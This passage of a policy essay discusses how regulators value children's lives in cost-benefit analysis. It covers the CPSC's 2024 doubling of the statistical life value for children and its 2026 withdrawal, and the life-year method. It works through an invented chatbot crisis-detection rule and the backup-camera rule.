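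Kniesner also argued from equality. Women live longer than men on average, but American law doesn't let pension plans pay them less per year for that reason, because any particular woman may die young. Likewise, he argued, no particular child is sure to outlive a particular adult. CPSC replied that a statistical life describes an average across many people, and that children have more years ahead of them on average. This is a fair answer to the pension comparison, but it supports a premium based on life expectancy better than it supports a flat doubling.

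Kniesner and Viscusi suspected that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wanted to make a bad rule, its window-cord standard, look good. That standard may well have prompted the proposal. But CPSC had commissioned the review of how to value children's lives by 2018, four years before it issued the standard, so it didn't come up with the idea to justify that rule.

### CPSC returns to a single value

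On February 24, 2026, CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) restored a single VSL for all ages. The agency repeated many of the critics' points about the small number of surveys and the abrupt change in value at age 18. It added that other agencies use one value, that courts might strike down rules based on a new method, and that doubling the value looked like a way to inflate benefits. It also warned that the same reasoning could lead it to give less weight to protecting old people.

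The notice misdescribes the policy it ended. It says the 2024 guidance used the higher value "for purposes of sensitivity analysis," but the guidance explicitly applied that value to the agency's main estimates. The notice also says the guidance did not define the age at which childhood ends, but also criticizes the sudden drop in value at 18. In a press release, CPSC accused the previous leadership of "double-counting the lives of children," but the guidance counted each death once, at a higher value.

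The legal argument is also weaker than it looks. The notice cites a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down the window-cord standard, but the passage it quotes is about "the number of arithmetic mistakes" in the agency's analysis. CPSC had not yet issued the guidance, so the court could not have been ruling on it.

The thin evidence is a better reason for the withdrawal, though it also counts against using a single value for adults and children. Hardly anyone has shown that people value children's safety at exactly the adult rate. An agency that can't measure the difference still has to use some number, and using the adult one is a choice. Reporting the result both ways, as Robinson suggests, would at least show readers when that choice decides the outcome.

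### What other governments advise

The OECD has also become more cautious. In 2012 it recommended multiplying the adult value by 1.5 to 2.0 for children, but in its 2025 guidance it advises against any premium because it found no "sufficiently robust evidence" to justify one. According to Robinson and colleagues, Norway's finance ministry recommended in 2012 that the value be doubled for children, so CPSC's policy was less unusual internationally than within the US government.

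The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advises agencies on cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4. The 2003 version is in force again because OMB dropped its 2023 revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order at the end of January had required this.

The change made little difference on this point. Under both versions, the values for children should be at least as large as those for adults, unless there is good evidence otherwise. Agencies may therefore use a higher value for children, but Kniesner and Viscusi note that OMB had cautioned them against adjusting the VSL for age. An agency that follows the 2003 circular can safely use one value for everyone, and would have to defend a higher value for children.

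### Counting years of life

Another way to give children more weight is to value years of life. The value per statistical life year (VSLY) is the VSL spread over the discounted years that a person is expected to have left:

VSLY = r·VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^−L]

Here *L* is the number of years remaining and *r* is the annual discount rate, which makes later years of life count for less than earlier ones. At 3%, 40 remaining years equal about 23.1 discounted years. If an adult with 40 years left has a VSL of $13 million, each discounted year is worth $13 million ÷ 23.1, or about $562,000.

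An analyst values a younger person's life by multiplying the value of one discounted year by the person's discounted remaining years. Someone with 70 years left has about 29.1 discounted years, so her statistical life is worth about $16.4 million. This is 1.26 times the value for the adult with 40 years left, although she has 1.75 times as many years remaining. Her extra 30 years add relatively little because they are all at least four decades away, and discounting reduces them to a small fraction of their original value.

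The method avoids an abrupt change at 18 because the value falls gradually with age. But it assumes that a year of life is worth the same to everyone, and wage data suggest otherwise. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the VSL of American workers is $6.1 million at age 18, rises to $14.3 million at 46 and falls to $9.4 million at 62. If a year had a constant value, the 18-year-olds would have the highest VSL of the three.

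As with the gap between rich and poor, the low figure for 18-year-olds may partly reflect how little money they have. If economists extended the curve back into childhood, it would approach zero for small children, but Kniesner and Viscusi say no evidence supports doing so.

Counting life years also lowers the value of old people's lives. In a simple version without discounting, Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that a VSL of $12 million for a 40-year-old would fall to $3.6 million at 75 and $1.9 million at 85. In a 2003 analysis of air pollution, the EPA tried valuing the lives of people over 65 at 37% less, but dropped the idea after a public outcry. When the CPSC issued its guidance in 2024, it knew of no regulatory agency that used life years in its main estimates, though the health department used them as a secondary check.

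### A chatbot safeguard

Suppose the government is considering a rule that would make chatbot companies detect teenagers in crisis and connect them with a person who can help. In this invented example, the rule costs $200 million a year and prevents 10 teenage deaths.

| Method | Value of each death prevented | Total benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for all ages | $13.0 million | $130 million | Fails by $70 million |
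| Life years, discounted at 3% | $16.4 million | $164 million | Fails by $36 million |
| CPSC's 2024 guidance | $26.0 million | $260 million | Passes by $60 million |

The safeguard passes only if each death is valued at $20 million or more, which is at least 1.54 times the adult VSL. Every ratio in CPSC's table is high enough except the Milan survey's, which is 1.2. A regulator could therefore reach either answer by choosing among published studies.

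When benefits are counted in life years, whether the safeguard passes the cost-benefit test depends on the discount rate. At 2%, a teenager's statistical life is worth about $17.8 million, and the safeguard still fails. It passes once the rate drops to just under 1%, and with no discounting the value reaches $22.8 million. The assumed 70 remaining years is also high, since a 15-year-old American can expect a little over 60. A more realistic figure would make the safeguard slightly harder to justify.

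The methods also give very different results for young adults. Those who died in the first group of death cases against OpenAI included a 17-year-old and a 23-year-old. CPSC's 2024 guidance would have valued preventing the 17-year-old's death twice as highly as preventing the 23-year-old's. If deaths are instead valued by the life years lost, discounted at 3%, the difference is about 4%. If the safeguard worked equally well at both ages, it is hard to see why it should be worth twice as much for the 17-year-old.

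The number of deaths prevented would be even less certain than the value of each. At $13 million per death, the safeguard would pass if it prevented 16 deaths a year, but at $26 million it would fail if it prevented only 7. No study has measured chatbots' effect on deaths precisely enough to distinguish 7 from 16. The calculation also leaves out suicide attempts that people survive and any teenagers who stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear it will alert someone.

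### Cameron Gulbransen and the rear-visibility rule

Congress can require a safety measure whatever the cost-benefit calculation shows. According to CPSC's withdrawal notice, Congress exempted the agency from cost-benefit analysis when it passed Reese's Law, which covers button batteries. The law is named after Reese Hamsmith, a toddler who died after swallowing one.

The death of another child led to the rule that put backup cameras in American cars. In 2002, two-year-old Cameron Gulbransen died when his father backed over him in their driveway on Long Island. Congress named a law after Cameron, and President George W. Bush signed it in 2008. The law ordered the Department of Transportation to improve what drivers can see behind them, in order to prevent backing accidents, "particularly incidents involving small children and disabled persons."

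The department repeatedly postponed the rule, and in 2013 Cameron's father joined a lawsuit to force it to act. The final rule, issued in March 2014, required new cars and light trucks to show the driver an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the vehicle, which in practice meant a camera. Every new vehicle had to comply by May 2018.

The department estimated that backing accidents killed about 210 people a year, 31% of them children under 5 and 26% people aged 70 or older. It expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. But manufacturers were already installing them in most new models, so it credited the rule with preventing only 13 to 15 deaths a year, along with more than 1,100 injuries. It estimated the rule's costs at $546 million to $620 million a year and its benefits at $265 million to $396 million.

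The rule's estimated costs exceeded its benefits by at least $150 million a year. Kniesner and Viscusi mention that Cameron's death raised the question of whether the analysis should have valued children's lives more highly. A CPSC-style doubling would not have closed the gap. If young children made up the same share of the deaths prevented as of all deaths from backing accidents, the rule would save four or five of them a year. The department's VSL at the time was about $9 million, so doubling it for those children would have added roughly $40 million to the annual benefits.

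Officials acknowledged the shortfall but defended the rule because Congress had required them to act and because, they argued, some of the benefits could not be expressed in money. Many of the victims were very young children, who can't protect themselves and have nearly their whole lives ahead of them. The driver is often a parent or another relative, so a camera can also spare someone from killing a child in his own family.

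Sparing a parent that experience is a real benefit, whether or not anyone knows the child's name. The usual VSL omits it because it is based on people's own risks. But this benefit alone would close the gap only if it were worth at least $10 million for each of the 15 deaths prevented, or more than $30 million for each young child. The department did not say whether it thought the benefit was that large, and it declined to give even a rough estimate, which made its conclusion hard to check.

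The legal scholar Cass Sunstein headed the White House's regulatory review office when the department proposed the rule. He later argued, in a 2019 article, that cameras also make parking and everyday driving easier, and that people may not appreciate this until they have owned one. If drivers value that convenience enough, the rule could be worth its cost without any premium for children's lives.
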